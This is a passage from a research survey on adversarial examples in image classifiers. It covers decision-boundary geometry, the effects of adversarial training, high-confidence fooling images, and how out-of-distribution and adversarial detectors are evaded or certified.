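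He and colleagues then designed an attack that looks for inputs that stay misclassified when moved a fixed distance in any of 19 random directions. It succeeded on every image, and region classification correctly labelled only 1% of the resulting digits and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 length of the change rose only from 0.18 to 0.25, while a random point in the defence's cube is typically 0.64 from the centre. The region of misclassified inputs just beyond the boundary therefore extends well past the adversarial example. On MNIST, the attack needed changes of 4.4 instead of 2.0, which are visible but leave the digits readable.

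Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, looked for paths between inputs that share a label. They started with a straight line between two inputs. If the line passed through another label, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then repeated the procedure on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, using a network trained on ImageNet. In one setting, they paired a natural image with an adversarial example that the network gave the same label.

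The researchers found a path for every kind of image pair, and on average it was only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. If the network mistakes an altered image for a puma, a chain of images that it also labels "puma" apparently connects that image to images of real pumas. The researchers could check only closely spaced points along each path, so they didn't prove that the whole path stays in one class. The result is less surprising if small changes can move almost any image into almost any class, because such changes can also bring a path back into the class when it leaves.

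### Random directions and random subspaces

In an earlier paper, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much an attacker loses by not choosing the direction freely. Suppose the attacker must stay within a random subspace of m dimensions, out of d in total, but can pick the best direction inside it. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary within the subspace is the score divided by the length of the part of the weight vector that lies in the subspace. The squared length of that part is on average m/d of the whole. The distance is therefore about

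√(d/m)

times the margin. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, this gives the familiar factor of about 55. An attacker who can use a random 1% of the dimensions needs changes only 10 times as long as the margin.

The same relation holds approximately for a neural network if its boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. When the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, their theorem requires a radius of at least about 500 times the margin.

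They tested the relation on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The subspaces had between a hundredth and a quarter of the input's dimensions, and the average distances were at most 10% above the prediction. In another test, they built a subspace from pictures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network misclassify a photograph.

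Oliver Sutton and his co-authors call the gap between the effects of attacks and noise a "paradox of apparent stability". In their CIFAR-10 experiment, small attacks changed the labels of most images, while random changes ten times as large mostly did not. A nearly flat boundary would have this effect.

### Boundaries that different models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many orthogonal directions lead from an image to an error. They attacked a fully connected MNIST network with changes of length up to 5 and found an average of 44 such directions per image. About 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions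 fooled the first network, and 2 of those also fooled the second.

These counts depend heavily on the allowed length. The method tilts every direction towards the gradient, and k orthogonal directions can each have up to 1/√k of their length along the gradient. So if the boundary is flat and at distance t, up to (5/t)² orthogonal changes of length 5 can cross it. A flat boundary at distance 0.75 would allow 44 such changes, so a high count doesn't imply that the boundary is curved or surrounds the image.

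Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. From each MNIST test image, they searched in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point. In the adversarial direction, a network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly larger than needed to fool one network would therefore usually fool the other. Towards images of another class, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 away, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The gaps between boundaries were much larger for attacks made on a support vector machine.

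One reason for the similarity is that accurate models tend to respond to the difference between the average images of two classes. Tramèr and colleagues moved handwritten 3s and 7s a distance of 4 in the direction of this difference, without using any model. This shift reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The convolutional network was harder to fool because its internal features preserved this direction less well.

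However, two models can be vulnerable to different small changes. The researchers gave two central pixels the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. A linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values, relied on it. Small changes still fooled both models, but the changes that worked on one failed on the other.

### Fifty directions from each image

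Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made the most detailed measurements of this kind. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and networks of two designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. They trained or obtained one ordinary and one adversarially trained version of each. For each image, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Search for the shortest change that alters the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
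2. Search for the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Choose 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first n changes, and find the boundary along each with a binary search.

The second step differs from the method of Tramèr and colleagues, who built orthogonal directions first and then reset any pixel values outside the valid range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the older construction on 100 digits, no two directions were still exactly orthogonal. The random directions used on MNIST by He and colleagues had the same problem. Directions can span just as many dimensions without being orthogonal, so the loss of orthogonality makes the older counts less reliable but doesn't refute them.

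The appendix gives each ResNet-50's accuracy at fixed l2 distances along the first ten directions. The table shows these accuracies as the number of images, out of 100, whose label changed within each distance.

| Network | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
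| Adversarially trained | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.5 of every image in all ten directions. Most of the increase in distance came in the first few directions, but the distance kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth.

A linear classifier with ten classes could not produce this pattern, because only nine independent directions affect the differences between its scores. If pixel limits didn't interfere, the search would stop after at most nine steps. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, so the networks' boundaries must bend or have many more faces, unless errors in the search account for the extra directions.

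Random directions between the 50 also tended to reach the boundary within a short distance. If the boundary were flat, half of all random directions in a 50-dimensional space containing the shortest change would never reach it, and the rest would typically have to go about seven times as far as the shortest change. For one image, the average distance measured along random directions in the full 50-dimensional space was only 0.093. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

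Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces. They regard this as evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated, and against Yu and colleagues' 2019 proposal that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. A random direction in a 50-dimensional space would almost never hit an isolated point or a narrow spike.

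The conclusion is less certain for the subspaces as a whole, because the researchers recorded a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. In some subspaces, as few as about 40% of the random directions met this condition for the ordinary network, and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably further away in the directions they dropped, so the recorded averages are probably too low. An attacker who has to submit a valid image can't use those directions.

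The distance also grew faster on MNIST. For an ordinary network, the boundary was within a distance of 2 for about 98% of digits in the first direction, 51% in the third and 5% in the tenth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. Most pixels in a digit are already near pure black or white, which leaves less room for changes.

Fifty directions are less than 2% of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and 100 small images are a narrow sample. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, though five runs on MNIST gave similar results. The experiment didn't include ImageNet photographs, which have about 49 times as many dimensions. A resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggests that l2 distances may grow or shrink with image size, depending on the data.

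### Which way the boundary bends

At each point, a curved surface has orthogonal directions, called principal directions, each with its own curvature. Paiton and colleagues count the curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the natural image and negative where it bends away. They measured the curvature for 50 images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. The ResNet-50 networks for this test used a smooth activation function, because curvature isn't defined at the kinks of a ReLU network.

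Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. For ordinary networks, the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative. The boundary was more curved within the subspaces the search found than in random ones, and more curved next to adversarial examples than at points between two test images.

This agrees with what Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2018 around 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They found that the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with more negative than positive curvature. The strongly curved directions were largely the same across images, and networks were especially vulnerable to changes along them.

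Negative curvature may explain why region classification worked on ordinary adversarial examples. If the boundary were flat, about half of random steps from a point just beyond it would return to the original class. He et al. found that small steps in nearly every direction returned to that class. If the boundary bends away from the natural image on all sides, the region of errors is narrower than a half-space near its tip, so most random steps leave it.

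But negative curvature makes the 50 nearby directions harder to explain, because a boundary that bends away from the image gets farther away as one moves sideways. The search must therefore have followed the minority of directions with positive curvature or reached other parts of the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers used incorrect formulas for curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius. A formula published by Poole and colleagues in 2016 had an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. However, one extra zero among ten otherwise correct values would produce exactly this error. The results for other spheres fit the same explanation, and one extra zero hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions.

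Another version of the formula, which does not scale the gradient to length 1, had far larger errors. Fawzi and colleagues printed their formula without this scaling in 2018. The omission may be a misprint, because they describe the affected term as a projection, which it is only if the gradient has length 1. Either way, their main findings match those of Paiton and colleagues.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (March 2026), Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measured the size of a network's decision boundary rather than the distance to it. They picked random points in a region of the input space and used the fast gradient sign method to check which lay within a small distance ε of the boundary. The share that did is roughly proportional to the area of the boundary in that region. The estimate is too low when the attack misses a nearby boundary, which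 they found happens often far from the data, where gradients can vanish.

They varied the training of networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Among convolutional networks, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate on ordinary test images. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks. But a smaller boundary doesn't have to be further from the data. In the two-dimensional example with classes at x = −1 and x = 1, tilting the straight boundary brings it closer to both classes without necessarily making it much longer.

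### What adversarial training changes

Ordinary training tends to move the decision boundary closer to the data. Mickisch and colleagues observed this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found signs that adversarial training can prevent it.

In Paiton and colleagues' experiment, the median distance to a label change in the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. He and colleagues used a different attack and different networks and found similar average l2 distances on CIFAR-10, 0.18 for an ordinary network and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one. The true margins could still be smaller, but the agreement makes it less likely that a weakness of one attack explains the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

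The effect was much smaller on MNIST, where He and colleagues' average distance rose only from 2.0 to 2.5. They had trained that network to resist l-infinity changes, which doesn't necessarily give it a large l2 margin. They also searched along 1,000 random directions from each CIFAR-10 image and 1,568 from each MNIST digit. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away in these directions on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. The MNIST result fits Ford and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained MNIST network classified noisy digits poorly.

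An earlier form of adversarial training had even less effect on the boundary. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, it increased the gap between two MNIST networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63 in the adversarial direction. An attacker who crossed the first network's boundary at a distance of 1.64 would need a change of about 2.3 to fool the adversarially trained network as well, still well below the limit of 5.

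Adversarial training also flattened the boundary in Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and made its distance from an image vary less with direction. Both properties differed much more between training methods than between the two network designs. The wrong labels near an image also became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet-70.

Changes to the images became noticeable at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but only after the fiftieth for the ordinary one. The length of a change alone was a poor guide to how it looked to people. One change of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, partly by adding shapes like wheels, while a change of length 1.2 left a horse clearly recognisable. Random noise can also affect people more than a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added very strong noise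 to digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still labelled about half correctly.

### The gap between the classes

The distance between images of different classes limits how large the margins can be. If the nearest pair of images from two classes is 2r apart, no classifier that labels both correctly can have a margin above r on both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these gaps in four image datasets and found that r was much larger than the changes attackers usually make in experiments. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, r was several times the usual limit on those changes, according to *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024).

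The 2020 paper proves that a classifier with this margin exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest possible natural image, so its boundary is the decision axis that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe. The researchers also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, as evidence that networks can represent such a classifier.

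This classifier requires access to every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be inaccurate. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* points out that an image can be far from all other classes but even further from the training images of its own class, so its nearest neighbour has the wrong label. The measured gaps also come from finite datasets, and a larger collection of photographs could contain closer pairs.

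Training may also be unable to use the whole gap. Kienitz (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, calculated the largest change that training can include without producing wrongly labelled examples. On common image datasets, this limit was less than half the smallest distance between neighbouring images. Training with larger changes made networks less accurate and less robust.

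Even so, current networks fall well short of the margins that the gaps allow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images they label correctly under attack. On 3 April 2026, the top network for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, labelled 42.66% of test images correctly under l-infinity attacks and 75.22% when the images were unaltered. The attacks therefore caused errors on about a third of all test images, more than the quarter it got wrong without attack. The network dates from 2023, and its developers trained it with an additional 50 million synthetic images.

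Robust accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In a copy of that leaderboard from around 2024, on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the top network scored 71.07%. Later networks may have done better.

The second-ranked network on the CIFAR-100 list is the top-ranked network with an extra processing step. The step seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78% under RobustBench's standard attacks, but an attack adapted to the step reduced robust accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's.

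## Inputs far from all data that still receive confident labels

An attacker who has no particular photograph to disguise can start from static, a blank image or anything else of the right size. The classifier still has to pick one of its classes, and it often does so with high confidence. A network's confidence in class k is a probability that it computes from its class scores f₁ to f_K:

e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

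The softmax formula, which turns a classifier's scores into confidences, depends only on the differences between the scores. A class that scores ten points higher than each of nine others gets a confidence of 99.96%, whether or not the training data contained anything like the input.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made "fooling images", which people can't recognise but networks label with near certainty. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a changed image if the network gives it higher confidence for some class than it gave any earlier image. In one version, each pixel changes separately and the images look like static. In the other, a small formula computes every pixel from its position, which produces regular patterns.

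Against a network for handwritten digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the static images reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of them contained a recognisable fragment of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. An attacker who had to fool the average of three different networks could still reach 90% confidence for 231 classes.

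Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region for one class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An input deep inside such a region can be far from every boundary and from every training image.

They also tried retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. This failed on digits, where evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred using the same kind of formula, into the new class. It had learned to recognise how the images were made, which would not necessarily help against those made in another way.

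### Why confidence grows with distance

The classifier sign(x) has the score x, which keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks behave similarly in almost every direction. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it.
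2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions and it can't revisit any of them, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to α, so its confidence approaches 1.

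The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. For a given network, such ties occur only for a negligible set of inputs unless two classes have exactly the same v_k in some region. Hein and colleagues consider such identical v_k hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

For example, suppose a network has one input x and two classes. The score of the first class is σ(x) − 0.9σ(x − 1), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the score of the second is always 0. At x = 1, the first class has a score of 1 and a confidence of 73%. Beyond x = 1, its score is 0.1x + 0.9, which grows a tenth as fast as it did between 0 and 1. The confidence still rises to 88% at x = 11, 99.7% at x = 50 and 99.998% at x = 100. For negative x, both scores are zero and the confidence stays at 50%, so the theorem has to exclude this case. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction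 for overconfidence, only means that x has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

By contrast, a classifier that adds up bumps centred on training examples gives every class about the same confidence far from the data, because all its scores fade to zero there. Suppose there are ten classes, each bump has height exp(−d²) at distance d, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Then, by the formula of Hein and colleagues, each class gets between 9% and 11% for every input more than 2.7 from all training points. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the theorem also does not apply to networks with layer normalisation. This step rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input, which keeps the final scores bounded, but they can still differ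 by enough to give a confidence of 99.99%.

An image can't be scaled up indefinitely, because its pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested how far the scaling has to go by multiplying images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and most of the results were not valid images. The researchers then made the images valid by resetting every value above 1 to 1. The theorem doesn't cover these images, but on each of four datasets, the networks still labelled at least 98.7% of them with confidence above 95%. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at the maximum, so the images are mostly white with scattered darker values.

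Training can lower confidence on chosen kinds of input. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal confidence to every class when shown noise images. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks in their top class, where the minimum possible is 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
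|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

After training on plain noise, networks still gave confident labels to inputs right next to the noise images. Training on altered noise removed most of those inputs and even reduced confidence on attacked photographs, without increasing test error. It did not change confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs of unfamiliar objects. The theorem still applies to these networks, and the median scaling factor on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.

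Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs to the network. The new class's score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. The ordinary scores are linear in those outputs, so the squares eventually outgrow them. Rashid and colleagues use this to prove that in a ReLU network, the new class has the highest score far enough from the data in almost every direction. But the proof sets no limit on how far that is, so it gives no guarantee for inputs with valid pixel values.

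### The dimension of confident regions

Fooling images prove that confidently labelled static exists, but not how common it is, which Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure. For each class, they studied the set of all valid images that a network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started from a uniform noise image, followed the gradient that raises confidence in the class, and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%.

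They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the samples' variances along D orthogonal directions (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is m. If one direction has variance 10 and ten others have variance 1, it is only 3.6, because one direction dominates. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. With limited samples, it gives only a lower bound.

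| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident inputs, standard network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

For a standard ImageNet network, the set of inputs assigned to one class with at least 80% confidence had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills much of the input space, so every image is close to it, including natural images of other classes.

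They support the argument with a simplified model, in which the confident set is a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula has a simple explanation. The difference between two random points in the unit cube has variance 1/6 in each direction, and every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that amount. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

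In the simulation, the radii range from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. The formula then gives a squared distance of about 509 for d = 20 and 11 for d = 3,072. The simulation gives about 50 in the second case; the formula's value is lower because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The size of the set matters as much as its dimension. With R = 1, a set of the full 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of 468, almost as far away as the 20-dimensional set with R = 19.3.

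Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had confident sets of lower dimension, and the search had to move further from noise to reach them. For the networks whose confident sets had the lowest dimensions, the average squared distance from the starting noise was about 600, more than the 512 expected between two random images. For standard networks, it was close to zero. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

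Samples from most networks looked like static, even those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140.

They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They searched for images whose similarity to a text was at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar texts, the participation ratio was above 135,000. It was just as high for the nonsense text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Natural images typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions, and white noise scores 0.25, so the set above 0.6 probably contains few ordinary photographs of bedrooms. The experiment shows that static found this way can match any text better than real photographs match theirs, but it doesn't measure the set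 of images that CLIP would normally accept as bedrooms.

### Does the dimension explain the attacks?

All of these confident sets have the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, for both robust and standard networks. Confidence changes continuously with the input, so if one image has a confidence of 95%, all images in some small ball around it are above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions.

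That spread depends on where the search starts. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio equals the number of dimensions, D, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. An estimate from N samples is lower by a factor of about 1 + D/N, which gives 3,063 for the million samples used for CIFAR-10. The measured value for the standard network was about 3,060. For ImageNet, a million samples of pure noise would give about 131,000, also close to the measured value. The search stops at the first confident image, which is very near the start for a standard network, so its samples are still mostly the original noise. Consistent with this, the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variance is about 0.1 in most directions, compared with 0.083 for uniform noise.

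The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly describes the starting points. The experiment does show that, for any chosen class, almost any noise image is close to an image that a standard network confidently assigns to that class. Salvatore and colleagues also started searches from natural images and found slightly shorter distances, but they didn't report the dimension of those samples. For a standard network, that dimension would probably be far lower, because the samples would still be close to photographs.

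This also complicates the comparison of 18 networks. A search that travels further retains less of the original noise, so its samples can have a lower participation ratio just because the confident set is further away. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. But the starting points don't explain the recognisable horses and deer.

The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison between standard and robust networks. Standard networks often give test images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks give correctly labelled ones only 60–70%. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects inputs with unusually high confidence, which are likely to be rarer and harder to reach. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

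Even a fair comparison would show only a correlation. Adversarial training moves boundaries away from the data, which could both raise robust accuracy and shrink the confident sets without either causing the other. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. If a network were trained to do this without attacked images and its robust accuracy rose, that would be much stronger evidence for the explanation.

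### A detector has a boundary too

Developers often respond to unfamiliar inputs by adding a detector that rejects them. A detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so it is also a classifier, with two classes and a decision boundary. The attacker now needs an input that falls on the accepted side of the detector's boundary and that the original classifier gives the label the attacker wants.

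Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors from seven papers. Some of these were additional neural networks, and others looked for unusual statistics or checked whether blurring changed the label. One of the attacks shows how little the second boundary adds. Suppose the classifier has N class scores, and the detector has a score D that is positive for suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner define an extra class with the score

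(D + 1) × (the highest class score).

If the highest class score is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class has a score of 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it has a score of 4 and the ordinary class wins. The classifier and detector now form a single classifier with N + 1 classes, and an ordinary white-box attack can search for an input that this classifier assigns to the target class.

This detector had caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attackers did not know about it. The combined attack succeeded every time, and the average l2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

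Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a model of the training distribution would do better, because it could identify fooling images by their low probability. But *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a 2019 demonstration that deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar datasets than to their training data.

### Attacks that start outside the distribution

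Carlini and Wagner started from natural images of the classifier's own classes, but Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, started from images outside those classes. One detector they tested, ODIN, divides the network's scores by a large constant, changes the input slightly, and rejects it if the resulting confidence is low. It caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each unfamiliar dataset. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, ODIN missed 69–82% of the images that started as photographs or digits, and at 16/255 it missed 97–99.8%. The attack raises the network's confidence in a chosen class, and ODIN uses high confidence as evidence that an input resembles the training data.

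A second detector, based on a network trained to give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, missed at most 47.5%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that uninformative gradients hindered their attack, so a better attack might raise that figure.

Adversarial training was also less effective against attacks that started from images outside the distribution. The table shows how often an attack with a limit of 8/255 made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network assign the label the attacker chose.

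| Starting images | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |

Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its label constant near training images, and noise is far from them. But starting from an unfamiliar input doesn't always help the attacker. Digits were harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images, and even attacks that started from noise rarely reached the class the network rated least likely.

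The noise result suggests that some of the long distances Salvatore and colleagues measured for robust networks may be overestimates, because their search doesn't look for the shortest route. A change of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74, and the successful attacks from noise had an average confidence of 86%. Despite this network's adversarial training, most noise images are therefore close to an image that it confidently assigns to a randomly chosen class.

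Sehwag and colleagues partly protected the network by adding a background class and including it in adversarial training. With 5,000 ImageNet photographs in the background class, the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 instead reduced it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over between datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point with one background dataset and 3.1 points with four. Sehwag and colleagues say that protecting against every kind of unfamiliar input remains the main challenge.

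Recent detectors have the same weakness. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe the leading ones as highly susceptible to attack. An attacker can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, or make an ordinary input look unfamiliar so that the system rejects it. Their detector adds random noise to an input many times and uses the median and spread of the resulting scores, which tend to vary more for unfamiliar inputs. It resisted gradient attacks in both directions much better than earlier detectors. Adding more noise improved its resistance but made it less accurate on unattacked inputs, and there is no proof that it would withstand a different attack.

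### Detectors with guarantees

Learners that receive a whole batch of test inputs before rejecting any can offer guarantees against arbitrary inputs, but a detector that evaluates each input separately needs stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, but that it becomes possible if a gap of known size τ always separates them. The detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. No such gap is guaranteed when an attacker starts from a natural image and changes it slightly.

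Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, measure distances inside the network. Their classifier abstains if an input's internal representation is unusually far from the training examples of the predicted class. They prove that, with high probability, an attacker who starts from a training image must either trigger an abstention or make a change of at least

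(distance between classes − spread within a class) / K.

Both distances are estimates of extreme values, and K limits how much faster the representation can change than the input. The bound provides no guarantee if the classes are not well separated in the representation, and only a weak one if K is large. The experiments used the fast gradient sign method, which is not designed to evade the detector.

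Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs come with a guarantee that covers only false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests one against an attacker who moves the internal features of each unfamiliar input towards those of the nearest familiar one. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6%, as guaranteed. But the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% without an attack to 21.6% when the attacker moved the features a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when the attacker moved them three quarters of the way.

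*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector guaranteed to reject every successful attack within a stated l2 distance ε of a correctly classified input. The guarantee relies on a limit L on how fast the network's scores can change. A successful attack gives another class a higher score than the correct one, but a change of length ε can shift the difference between two scores by at most a constant times Lε. The new highest score therefore exceeds the second highest by at most that amount, and the detector rejects every input whose top two scores are that close.

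The detector can reject many clean images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them, and adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%. A high rate is hard to avoid when boundaries are so close to the data. Paiton and colleagues found a label change within 0.5 of each of the 100 images they tested on an ordinary network, so a detector that rejected everything that close to a boundary would have rejected them all. The proof also depends on L, which isn't known for most trained networks. Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input, and the proof then covers only the cases where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, these were 62–82% of successful attacks.

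Robustness guarantees that hold within a stated distance do not cover attackers who go beyond it. A fooling image classified with 99.99% confidence has a large gap between its top two scores, so a detector that flags only small gaps will accept it.

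## What attackers of deployed classifiers do

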